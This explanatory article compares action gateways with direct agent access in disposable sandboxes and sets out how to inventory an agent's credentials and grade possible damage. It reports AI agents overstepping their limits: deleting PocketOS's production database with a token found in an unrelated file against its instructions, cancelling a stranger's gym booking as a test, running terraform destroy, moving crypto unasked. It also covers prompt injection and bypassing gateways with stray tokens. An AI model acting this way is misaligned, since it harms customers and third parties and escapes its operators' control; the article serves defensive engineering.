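# When AI agents need an action gateway, and when direct access in a disposable sandbox is enough

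## What an action gateway does and what the alternative is

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, running commands and using the results. Agents now answer customers, change code and manage servers, and most of that work requires access to an important system, such as a billing service or a production database. They get access with a credential, which is a key or token that the system accepts as proof that a request comes from someone entitled to make it.

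Whoever sets up the agent has to decide where to keep that credential. With direct access, the agent holds the credential and calls the system itself. With mediated execution, the agent can act on the system only through an action gateway, a service that checks the agent's requested actions against rules and carries out the allowed ones with credentials the agent never sees. The serious alternative to a gateway is direct access with two precautions. The operator gives the agent short-lived credentials, which expire after minutes or hours, and runs it in a disposable sandbox, an isolated environment that holds nothing of lasting value and that the operator can destroy and rebuild at any time.

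### How a tool call becomes a change in a real system

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a definition of its inputs. When the model requests a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions as they happen, describes a typical case in which a user asks for a summary of third-quarter sales to be emailed to the leadership team. The agent calls a database tool and then an email tool, both running with credentials derived from the user's identity.

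Errico distinguishes the output of such an action from its effect. The output is what the tool returns to the agent, perhaps just the word "success". The effect is the change in the outside system, which remains after the agent has stopped. Some effects are irreversible, and some cascade, causing further changes in connected systems.

When ordinary software calls a billing service, a programmer has specified the calls in advance. With an agent, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the user states a goal and the agent selects the operations as it gathers information, so two routes to the same goal may touch different data and have different side effects. Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in material such as a customer's email and follows them as if they came from its user. Many agents, especially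 coding agents, also have a command line, which together with a working token can let them perform any operation the token permits, even if their official list of tools is short.

### Refunding order 1182 with direct access

Suppose a support worker at a shop tells an agent "refund order 1182". Before the agent started, the operator placed a token for the billing service in the agent's environment. The agent looks up the order, finds that it came to $450, and sends the billing service a refund request for that amount with the token attached. The billing service checks that the token is valid and that its scope (the operations, resources and environments a credential permits) includes refunds. It then issues the refund and returns a confirmation, which the agent passes on to the worker.

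This is quick to build and has few parts that can break. But the only checks are the billing service's own, and they mostly concern the token. If the token covers refunds in general, a request for order 1128 passes the token check just as one for order 1182 does, and so does a request that a prompt injection produced. The billing service may also have limits, such as refusing to refund more than the customer paid, but it cannot compare the request with what the support worker typed.

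The token can also leak, because it sits where the agent's code runs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, and restricting egress, the network traffic leaving an environment, reduces the ways to get it out. Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, the model or an attacker.

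None of this reverses a mistaken refund. Even if the operator destroys the sandbox a second later, the money has already moved in the billing system, which is outside the sandbox.

### The same refund through a gateway

AWS's *Policy Overview*, documentation for a commercial gateway from Amazon's cloud business, uses a refund as its example. The path below follows that example but changes the order number to 1182 and adds human approval from another design.

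1. The agent submits a structured request. It names the refund tool and gives the arguments: order 1182, amount 450.
2. The gateway establishes who is asking. A signed token accompanies the request, and AWS's gateway reads a user ID, a username and a role from it. Errico asks for more, with separate identities for the person, the service account and the agent's session, so that an investigator can later tell on whose behalf the agent acted.
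3. The gateway checks the operation and its arguments against rules. AWS's sample rule permits the refund tool only for a user named "refund-agent" and only for amounts under $500. The starting point is refusal: at least one rule must permit the request, and a single rule that forbids it overrides any number that permit it.
4. If the rules require it, a person decides. The gateway in InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* returns the status "Pending" for high-risk actions. The agent can retry only after an outside system, such as Slack or Jira, has issued a signed approval.
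5. The gateway carries out the refund with its own credential for the billing service, or hands the approved job to a separate worker process that has one.
6. The gateway records the request, the decision and the outcome.
7. The gateway returns the result to the agent. After a refusal the agent receives an error, and the billing service never receives a call at all.

The $450 refund passes. When AWS tests its rule with a refund of $750, the expected result is a refusal.

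The agent still holds the token that identifies it to the gateway. A thief with a copy of the token could request refunds under $500. If no other service accepts the token, the thief could do only what the gateway's rules allow.

Those rules are enforced exactly as written, so they can block legitimate actions and allow mistaken ones. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language for writing them, states a limit of "$500 or less", but its sample rule allows only amounts under 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. A mistaken $450 refund of order 1128 would go through, because the rule doesn't check which order the support worker meant. The rule also applies to each call separately, whereas Errico argues that a gateway should consider the user's original request and everything the agent has done since. Reading customer records and sending email may each be fine, but doing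 one right after the other may be a data leak.

A gateway's protections depend on complete mediation, which means that every route to a protected system goes through the gateway. If the agent can read a configuration file containing an old billing token that still works, it can bypass the gateway and access the billing system directly.

### Services that resemble an action gateway

Several products with "gateway" in their name do a different job. A model gateway sits between the agent and the language model. Anthropic documents one for its coding agent, Claude Code. It authenticates developers, tracks usage, applies budgets, keeps logs and forwards each request to the model provider with the organisation's credential. Kubernetes, the open-source system for running software across many servers, uses "AI gateway" in much the same sense. Its *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026) lists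 limits on tokens (the pieces of text by which providers meter models, not credentials), access controls on model services, and inspection of traffic for routing, caching and filtering.

A model gateway is easier to confuse with an action gateway because it also holds a credential on the agent's behalf, but that credential gives access only to the model. The conversation in which the model outputs a request for a refund passes through the model gateway, and a filter there might catch a suspicious message. The agent's program then sends the refund request to the billing service by another path. An organisation can therefore have strict budgets and complete logs for its models but no control over what its agents do with customers' money.

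The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, has become the usual format for offering tools to agents. An MCP server lists its tools and runs the ones that requests name. It may also hold the billing token itself, so that the agent never sees it. An action gateway does this too, but it also checks requests. The protocol does not supply that check, so an MCP server can be mistaken for a safeguard. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes what can happen without such a check. Users of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, gave its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, and malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones.

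The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (July 2026), requires servers to validate inputs and implement "proper access controls", but it leaves the choice of controls to whoever writes the server. It only recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls. Two months earlier, the NSA reported that many implementations omitted authentication entirely. The July revision does not obviously help, since SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

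An MCP server can still be an action gateway if someone builds the checks into it or puts them in front of it. The AWS and InfoQ gateways both accept MCP requests. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the list of tools an agent can invoke from authorization, which governs what it may do. You can test whether a service works as a gateway by sending it a request that should fail, such as the $750 refund, and checking whether the billing service receives a call. The test can also reveal a gateway that isn't enforcing its rules. AWS, for example, offers a log-only mode for trying out rules, in which the gateway records its decisions but doesn't block requests.

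### Reach, blast radius and consequence

An agent's reach is everything it could read or change with any credential or connection it can obtain, whatever its task. The refund agent's task concerns one order, but its reach includes every order the billing token covers, and also the customer database if a password for it is in the same environment. Reach differs from scope, which applies to a single credential. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the user who asked.

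Blast radius is commonly used more loosely than it is here. Engineers who deliberately break parts of their own systems to test them used the term before agents existed. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter for such engineers, sets the goal of causing "only a few customers a small amount of pain", which combines the number of customers with the amount of pain. For agents, it is useful to separate the two. Blast radius here means how many systems, records and people one wrong action or run could affect, and consequence means how severe the resulting harm is and how far anyone can undo it.

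An action can have a large blast radius but slight consequences. If an agent puts the wrong label on a million customer records, an engineer can restore the old labels in an afternoon, provided they survive in a backup and nothing has acted on the new ones. An agent that sends one large payment to the wrong account affects only one record and perhaps two people, but the money may be gone for good.

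How serious an action is also depends on the system around it. A labelling mistake becomes serious if another program stops deliveries to every customer with that label. Deletion can be less serious with soft delete, which lets the system reverse a deletion for a set period before it removes the data. If an agent wipes a table on Monday and someone notices on Tuesday, there may be no lasting harm.

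### Why the question has no single answer

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute, defines risk as a measure that combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made agent failures less likely, while the potential damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

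The first trend alone does not guarantee smaller losses, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 runs and can do at most $1,000 of damage. The expected loss is at most $1 a run. A better model makes the mistake once in 10,000 runs, which reassures its operator enough to give it access to systems where one mistake could cost $1 million. The expected loss is now at most $100 a run. The average also doesn't reflect that a small company might survive a thousand small losses but not one large one.

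The likelihood also doesn't fall to zero. On a prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic found that single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. An agent that reads mail from the public gives strangers that many attempts. Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

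The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues instead that the benefits lost by not using them are now large enough to favour adoption, provided that engineers cap the damage. Both aim to limit the possible harm, which varies widely between agents. An agent that edits a copy of public code, in a container with no credentials and no network, gives a gateway almost nothing to protect. The refund agent can send money to the wrong person even if its sandbox works perfectly. A coding agent with a forgotten deployment key in its environment may also be able to cause harm outside its sandbox.

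## Listing everything the agent can reach

The first step is to list everything the agent could affect, which is usually far more than its task requires. A coding agent asked to fix one failing test on a developer's laptop normally has the developer's own file permissions and credentials. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, points out in its series *Coding Agent Horror Stories* that nothing checks the model's decisions before they run as commands. Unless someone has restricted the agent, it can do anything the developer could do from that laptop without typing another password.

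In April 2026 a coding agent with a task on a test system deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company.

### How a staging task reached production at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them.

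The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a service's data. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for the whole account. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later, the production database was gone, and as far as Crane could see, its backups were gone too.

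The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is consistent with the events.

The next morning, drivers who came to collect cars found that the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newer firms no longer had accounts in PocketOS's database, but Stripe, the payment service, kept billing them.

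The OECD incident monitor entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane reported that more than 30 hours after the deletion, the rental firms were working again with large gaps in their data, and Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. The missing data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

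Sources also give different dates for the deletion, which happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane's original post, dated 25 April as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), places it "yesterday afternoon", one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives 24 April. The OECD files the incident under 27 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives Friday, 25 April, but that day was a Saturday. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, which implies Saturday.

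### What Crane and Railway each say about it

Crane blames Railway for not warning, when the token was created, that a token for managing domains could also delete production data. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if anyone had known this, and that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource.

Railway's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts part of this. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment. Apps acting on a user's behalf could also get more detailed permissions through a separate login system. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work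 required.

Crane seems wrong about environments but right about the missing warning. Crane's complaint about operations largely holds, because Railway's three kinds of token differ in how much of an account they cover, and Abdelwahab mentions none that permits only domain changes. If PocketOS had needed to manage the domains of its live service, even a token limited to the production environment might have been able to delete the production volume. An inventory should therefore record everything a token permits, regardless of what its creator intended it for.

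The two accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes after he connected with Crane, 6abc reports. Most of the wait came before that, since Crane had tagged Cooper in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion on Friday. A usable copy existed throughout, but PocketOS couldn't see it or restore it without Railway.

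Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that API deletions can now also be undone within 48 hours. Railway also began delaying the deletion of the backups. These changes make the same mistake much easier to reverse, but an agent that finds an account-wide token can still make changes anywhere in the account.

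Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which keeps no tokens on disk and offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That can be true only for requests that go through the server. The PocketOS agent instead used a token from a file and `curl`, an ordinary command for sending web requests.

### Where to look

The search should run inside the agent's environment, under the agent's user account, because a system diagram shows only the access that someone intended to give. PocketOS's diagram, for example, would have shown a token for domains. The inventory should record each credential's name and location but not its value, so that nobody can steal credentials from the inventory itself.

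The first things to list are files, because the agent can usually read the developer's whole home folder as well as the project. Attackers already have a list of what to look for there. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes malware that searches more than 130 file paths, including the usual locations of credentials for Amazon's cloud, remote logins and publishing software packages. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* analyses an attack in which the attackers prompted victims' own AI agents to search the file system and list files likely to contain secrets.

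The agent's own files are easy to overlook. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that some were in stored chat transcripts or in a repository's history, where a password remains after someone deletes it from the current version.

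Many projects also contain files that tell agents how to work on the code. Radware's *The New .env* found passwords for production databases and keys for payment services in these files. In two-thirds of the repositories with such a leak, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a search of only the usual setup guides would miss it.

The next item is environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts. NVIDIA notes in its security advice for agents that the conventional recommendation is to supply secrets this way to keep them off disk. But an agent with a command line can print all of its variables by running `env`.

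An agent may expose credentials without any attacker involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, 22 November 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all of the computer's variables and exposed live passwords. The assistant later reported that it had leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions.

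The finding appears to come from NordLayer, a network security company, because TechRadar tags the article with the names of NordLayer and its product AI Scout. A month earlier, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered AI Scout as a way for companies to monitor AI tools, prompts and agents. NordLayer therefore has a commercial interest in alarming examples, and one example doesn't show how often this happens.

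Kevin Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recorded every message that coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, sent to their model providers. When asked to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. The request gave the agents good reason to open configuration files, and sending a password to a model provider is much less serious than publishing it. But developers often make requests like this, so it is safest to assume that an agent will read any secret stored near the files it works on.

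Command-line tools often stay logged in for weeks. Once a developer has logged in to GitHub's tool, for example, any program running under the same user account can use it, so the agent doesn't need to find the credential. The command `gh auth status` lists the logged-in accounts. Cloud providers' tools work similarly, but they also store profiles, each combining an account with a way to log in to it. A developer may have one for staging and another for production. The agent can switch between profiles by adding a few words to a command, so every profile belongs in the inventory, even those the task doesn't use.

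Connectors, such as MCP servers for email or customer records, need two checks. The first is whether their configuration files contain API tokens, which Knostic's *AI coding assistants leaking secrets* reports are common there. The second is whose access the connector uses. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's credentials. If a sales manager connects an agent to summarise meetings, the inventory should list everything the manager can see and edit.

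The list should also include the network destinations the agent can connect to. Some internal services accept any request from inside the company's network, so the agent may not need a credential to use them. On many cloud servers, a program can also request temporary credentials from a fixed local address. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound connections by default and allowing only the destinations the task requires, with controls the agent can't change. Without those restrictions, the list has to include the whole internet and everything on the office network. An allowed destination can also receive data, so an agent that can upload to a code-hosting site can upload any file it can read.

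The last place to look is the automation that the agent's output triggers. Suppose an agent has no production credentials and can only push code to a repository. If a push or merge automatically deploys the code, the agent can change the live service, and its code will run with that service's credentials. Railway, for instance, lets administrators hide an environment's settings and logs from ordinary team members, but according to Abdelwahab, those members can still trigger deployments to it by pushing code. An agent with such a member's access could therefore deploy code that reads settings the member isn't allowed to see.

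A setting determines whether a push deploys anything. Railway now shows it as a switch for each service connected to GitHub. If a colleague must approve each merge, the inventory should record that, along with whether the agent has any login it could use to approve its own work. Other output can trigger actions too. A new support ticket may start a refund process, and a payment system may import a shared spreadsheet every night.

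### Searching again from each credential

The first pass produces a list of places and a number of credentials. Each credential may give access to systems that hold further credentials, so the search has to continue from every one of them:

1. Identify every system that accepts the credential.
2. Establish what it permits there. Some providers will list a token's permissions. With others, try the operation that worries you on something worthless.
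3. Look in those systems for more credentials, such as a database password in a service's settings.
4. Add what you find to the inventory and repeat the steps for each new credential, until a complete pass finds nothing new.

A simple test could have revealed the problem at PocketOS. If Crane had tried to delete a new, empty volume with the domain token, the deletion would have succeeded, showing that the token's inventory entry should be "everything we have on Railway" instead of "web domains".

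If nobody can establish what a credential permits, it should be treated as having the broadest permissions its provider issues. A credential with administrator rights can often create new credentials for anything in the account, so its entry can be "the whole account", but any keys to other companies' services stored there still need following up. An expired credential can come off the list unless something on the machine can renew it, as many logged-in tools do automatically.

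### One forgotten token on a developer's laptop

At a hypothetical company that sells concert tickets online, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the staging version of the booking page. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, and a first list of what it can reach includes nothing very alarming.

| Where the search looks | What it finds | What the agent could read or change |
|---|---|---|
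| Project files | Source code and the staging database's password | The code and a database of invented customers |
| Environment variables | A test key for the payment service | Pretend payments |
| Logged-in tools | A GitHub login for one repository | Any branch except the main one |
| Cloud profiles | One profile, with read-only access to staging | Staging logs |
| Connectors | The issue tracker, under the developer's name | Every ticket the developer can see or edit |
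| Network | The whole internet | Can send out any file it can read |
| Automation | A push updates the staging site; a colleague must approve merges to the live site | The staging site |

The agent could wreck the staging site, edit tickets or leak the source code. Any of these would be a problem for the company, but no customer would lose money or a booking.

The developer then searches the rest of the home folder and finds a two-year-old script for setting up web addresses. It contains a still-valid token for the company's hosting account.

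| Pass | Where the search looks | What it finds | What the agent could read or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An old script in the home folder | A hosting token labelled "domains" | Apparently only web addresses |
| Second | Everything the hosting token permits | Access to the whole account | The live database, its backups and the settings of every service |
| Third | The live services' settings | The real payment key and the key for sending email | Refunds for any order, and email to every customer |

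With the token on the laptop, the agent could delete every booking, refund every ticket for a concert and email all the customers. Its task, model and instructions haven't changed. The inventory would have missed these actions if the developer had stopped after the first pass and believed the token's label.

The developer should revoke the token at the hosting company. Deleting the script isn't enough, since a backup or a repository's history may contain copies. A sandbox that contains only the project folder would also keep the old script away from the agent, but the agent would still have the staging password and any logins the developer brings in. After either change, the developer should repeat the search from inside the environment the agent will use.

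While the token remained on the laptop, the agent could also use it to reach the hosting account without going through a gateway. The company therefore needs an inventory of everything the agent can reach, even if it has already decided to buy a gateway.

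## Grading the damage an agent could do

An inventory lists a disposable test database and the power to refund every ticket for a concert as equal entries, so the next step is to grade each entry by the harm it could lead to. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

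Other official guidance also treats reversibility as central. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, bases an agent's risk on factors such as the scope and reversibility of its actions, and its autonomy. The Australian Government's technical standard for its agencies calls for human intervention in "irreversible or high-risk actions". It is hard to tell whether a particular action is reversible, because that often depends on a backup, a time limit or another company's software.

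Likelihood is best recorded separately from the grade. It changes with the model, the task and the environment, whereas a payment to the wrong person is just as hard to get back whichever model sent it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the environment matters. It compares offline replications of reported incidents with control versions that each lack only the hazard blamed in the report. One replication is based on a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's production database. In the replication, the agent has to fix a bug, but the project's tests recreate a table in a database shared with the live site, so running them wipes 1,206 live records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. The records survived in all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

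Across 108 replications, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of those without it. These aren't failure rates for ordinary work, because the researchers planted known hazards. But they suggest that a note naming the hazard, such as "the tests use the live database", is more useful in the likelihood column than a guessed percentage.

### Four questions to ask about each entry

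Impact and reversibility are hard to judge in the abstract, so four narrower questions help. An operator can answer most of them by looking something up or running a test.

The damage an agent could do depends partly on how many records or people one call can affect, and on how often the agent can repeat it. A database command may delete one booking or all of them, depending on the filter the agent writes. A refund call affects only one order, but an unattended agent making two calls a second could refund 7,200 orders in an hour. If the payment service allows only 20 refunds an hour, the agent can refund only 20. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a collection of incidents from the security company Cyera, describes a loop that made 2.3 million calls over a weekend and ran up a $47,000 bill.

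Whether damage can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices it. Railway, for example, allows 48 hours to undo a volume deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume at 6 pm on Friday and nobody notices until 9 am on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the undo has expired. For the main database, 48 hours would be ample because customers would complain within minutes.

Some harm grows the longer it goes unnoticed. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month and created duplicates of other services. The developer could have deleted the database in minutes at any point, but only discovered the problem six months later, from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

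Deleting logs can delay the discovery of other damage. In one of the cyber agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs updates receives a request to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The grade should also reflect who bears the harm. A developer whose agent deletes their own draft at least chose to run the agent, whereas customers and strangers did not and may never learn what happened. They can also suffer harm that remains after the data is restored. PocketOS got its database back, but too late for the drivers whose bookings were missing. The grade should therefore include what happens to people before the data is restored.

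Finally, a backup that nobody has ever restored may turn out to be incomplete. Testing one means restoring it into an empty system, timing the process and checking the date of the newest record. It's also worth checking whether the agent's credential can delete backups, by trying it on a worthless one. If it can, a single mistake could remove both the data and its backup.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were unrecoverable. Some of the easy cases needed only one command in Git, the usual program for keeping a project's earlier versions. Some of the unrecoverable cases involved work that nobody had yet saved in Git.

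### One stranger's place on a gym waiting list

An action can affect a single record and still be impossible to undo. On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an AI agent to book gym classes. The agent used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on one waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already removed the first person from the list as a test, and that he was now third.

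Andrew told the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. The gym's booking system refused attempts to make a booking or join a waiting list on another user's behalf. It had no such check on cancellations, so the agent could remove a stranger, who would then have to rejoin at the end of the list.

Accounts differ on the order of events. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the removal as a response to Andrew's request to move up. The Next Web, which quotes the agent's messages, puts the cancellation before the request. It also reports security researcher Florian Roth's view that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature offered. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), commenting a day after the ABC's report, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal. The sequence matters for deciding fault, but the stranger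 lost the place in both accounts.

This action affected about as few records as an action can, but the answers to the other three questions are worse. Andrew found out because the agent told him, but nobody appears to have told the person it removed. That person had no connection with Andrew or the agent. Nobody had checked whether the access that let the agent cancel also let it reverse the cancellation.

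The gym's staff might have been able to restore the stranger's place if someone had told them before the class, but not once it was over. It is also unclear who would owe the stranger anything. Technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC that the candidates include the user, the agent's designer, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable system.

An operator can test for one-way access like this in advance by creating a dummy customer, removing it with the agent's credential, and trying to put it back exactly as it was, including its position in any queue. If that fails, the operator can't undo the action on their own.

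### Disposable, recoverable or lasting

Three grades of damage are enough to decide whether an agent needs a gateway. An action is disposable if destroying and rebuilding the agent's environment would remove all of its effects. It is recoverable if it changes something of value but someone has tested a way to undo it, the undo will still work by the time anyone is likely to notice the change, and the organisation can remedy any remaining harm. Every other action is lasting, even if an untested undo exists.

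That default will be too pessimistic for some entries, but those are easy to correct, since one successful restore can move an entry from lasting to recoverable. If a grade is too optimistic, the operator may not find out until an incident.

Each entry in the inventory takes the grade of the worst action it permits. At the hypothetical ticket company, the forgotten hosting token could change a web address, which an engineer can change back. It could also delete the live database and its backups, so the token's grade is "lasting". Grading each action separately also helps, because the company may be able to replace the token with one that permits only the address changes. The inventory should list the number of people affected next to each grade, since "lasting" covers both one lost place in a queue and a million leaked records.

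The table gives examples from the ticket company. The disposable examples all involve test copies or temporary resources, because actions on the live systems are rarely disposable.

| System | Disposable | Recoverable | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production database | Wiping a temporary copy filled with invented customers | Deleting a table that a tested backup can restore | Removing a column whose contents exist nowhere else |
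| Customer records | Editing an invented customer in a test system | Changing a phone number when the record keeps the old one | Emailing one customer's details to another |
| Billing | Making a pretend payment with a test key | Creating a payout that staff can still cancel | Sending a payout that has settled in a stranger's account |
| Deployments | Breaking a preview site that only the agent uses | Releasing a broken page and then restoring the previous version | Releasing code that emails customers the wrong concert date |
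| Shared infrastructure | Deleting a temporary server that the agent created | Changing a network rule that a saved configuration can restore | Deleting the only encryption key for stored files |

These grades depend on circumstances. A broken booking page may do little harm on a quiet morning, but if it breaks just as tickets for a popular concert go on sale, fans may miss their chance to buy, and restoring the page an hour later won't help them.

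### How recoverable actions become lasting

In a production database, the usual risk is a migration, a scripted change to the database's structure. An engineer can remove an empty column that an agent adds to the bookings table, but if the agent removes the column that holds seat numbers, those numbers are permanently lost unless there is a backup. If the last backup ran at 2 am and the agent removes the column at 4 pm, restoring the backup won't recover seat numbers from the 14 hours of bookings in between, unless the database also keeps a log of every change.

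Undoing changes to customer records requires the old values. Suppose an agent marks 5,000 bookings as cancelled, but 300 of them were already cancelled. Setting all 5,000 back to "active" would reinstate 300 bookings that customers no longer want. With a history of the earlier values, an engineer can restore each booking correctly.

A wrong email address is also easy to correct until another program uses it. Once the company has emailed a concert ticket to the wrong person, correcting the address doesn't retrieve the ticket, and that person may use it before the intended recipient can. A delay before sending gives someone a chance to catch the mistake. How much deleted mail a user can recover depends on how long the mail service keeps it. Wang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw assistant that condensed a long conversation, lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted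 more than 200 emails.

In billing, an action can become harder to undo just because time passes. The ticket company may be able to cancel a payout to a concert organiser while the payment service still shows it as pending. Once the payout settles and the money is in the organiser's account, the company has to ask for it back. Its staff therefore need to know how long payouts stay pending and whether anyone checks them at weekends. Cryptocurrency leaves much less time, since a confirmed transfer generally can't be cancelled. Wang and colleagues include a $441,000 wallet transfer among their incidents.

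The damage from a transfer also depends on where the money goes. Halamish and Tokarev report that Claude Code, when asked to close one cryptocurrency position, moved about 1,446 USDT (a token designed to be worth one US dollar) between two of the user's own wallets. The user had not authorised this but still owned the money, and could presumably move it back. The damage would become lasting if a trade in the second wallet lost the money before the user did so.

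Engineers can often undo a deployment by restoring the previous version of the code. In a case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway and added a component that didn't work on the hosting platform, which crashed the production system. An emergency rollback restored the system, but the developer reported losing hours to the agent's mistakes.

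A rollback doesn't reverse what the new code did while it was live. If a release double-charges every customer for ten minutes, restoring the old version prevents more double charges but leaves the existing ones. The company can refund those, but it can't recall emails that the release sent. The rollback itself could also fail if the new version saved data in a format that the old one can't read.

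Shared infrastructure means the systems that several teams or products depend on, such as networks, login services and cloud accounts. Engineers often create these systems from configuration files with a tool such as Terraform, whose `terraform destroy` command deletes everything the tool manages. According to Wang and colleagues, Claude Code ran this command and removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community. Configuration files can recreate servers and networks but not the data stored on them, so deleting a server that holds a database can cause a lasting loss.

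Even a full rebuild takes time. Halamish and Tokarev cite an outage of about 13 hours at AWS after an agent decided to delete and recreate part of a production environment. When many products depend on the same system, that time has to count towards the grade for all of them.

### Why read access needs a grade too

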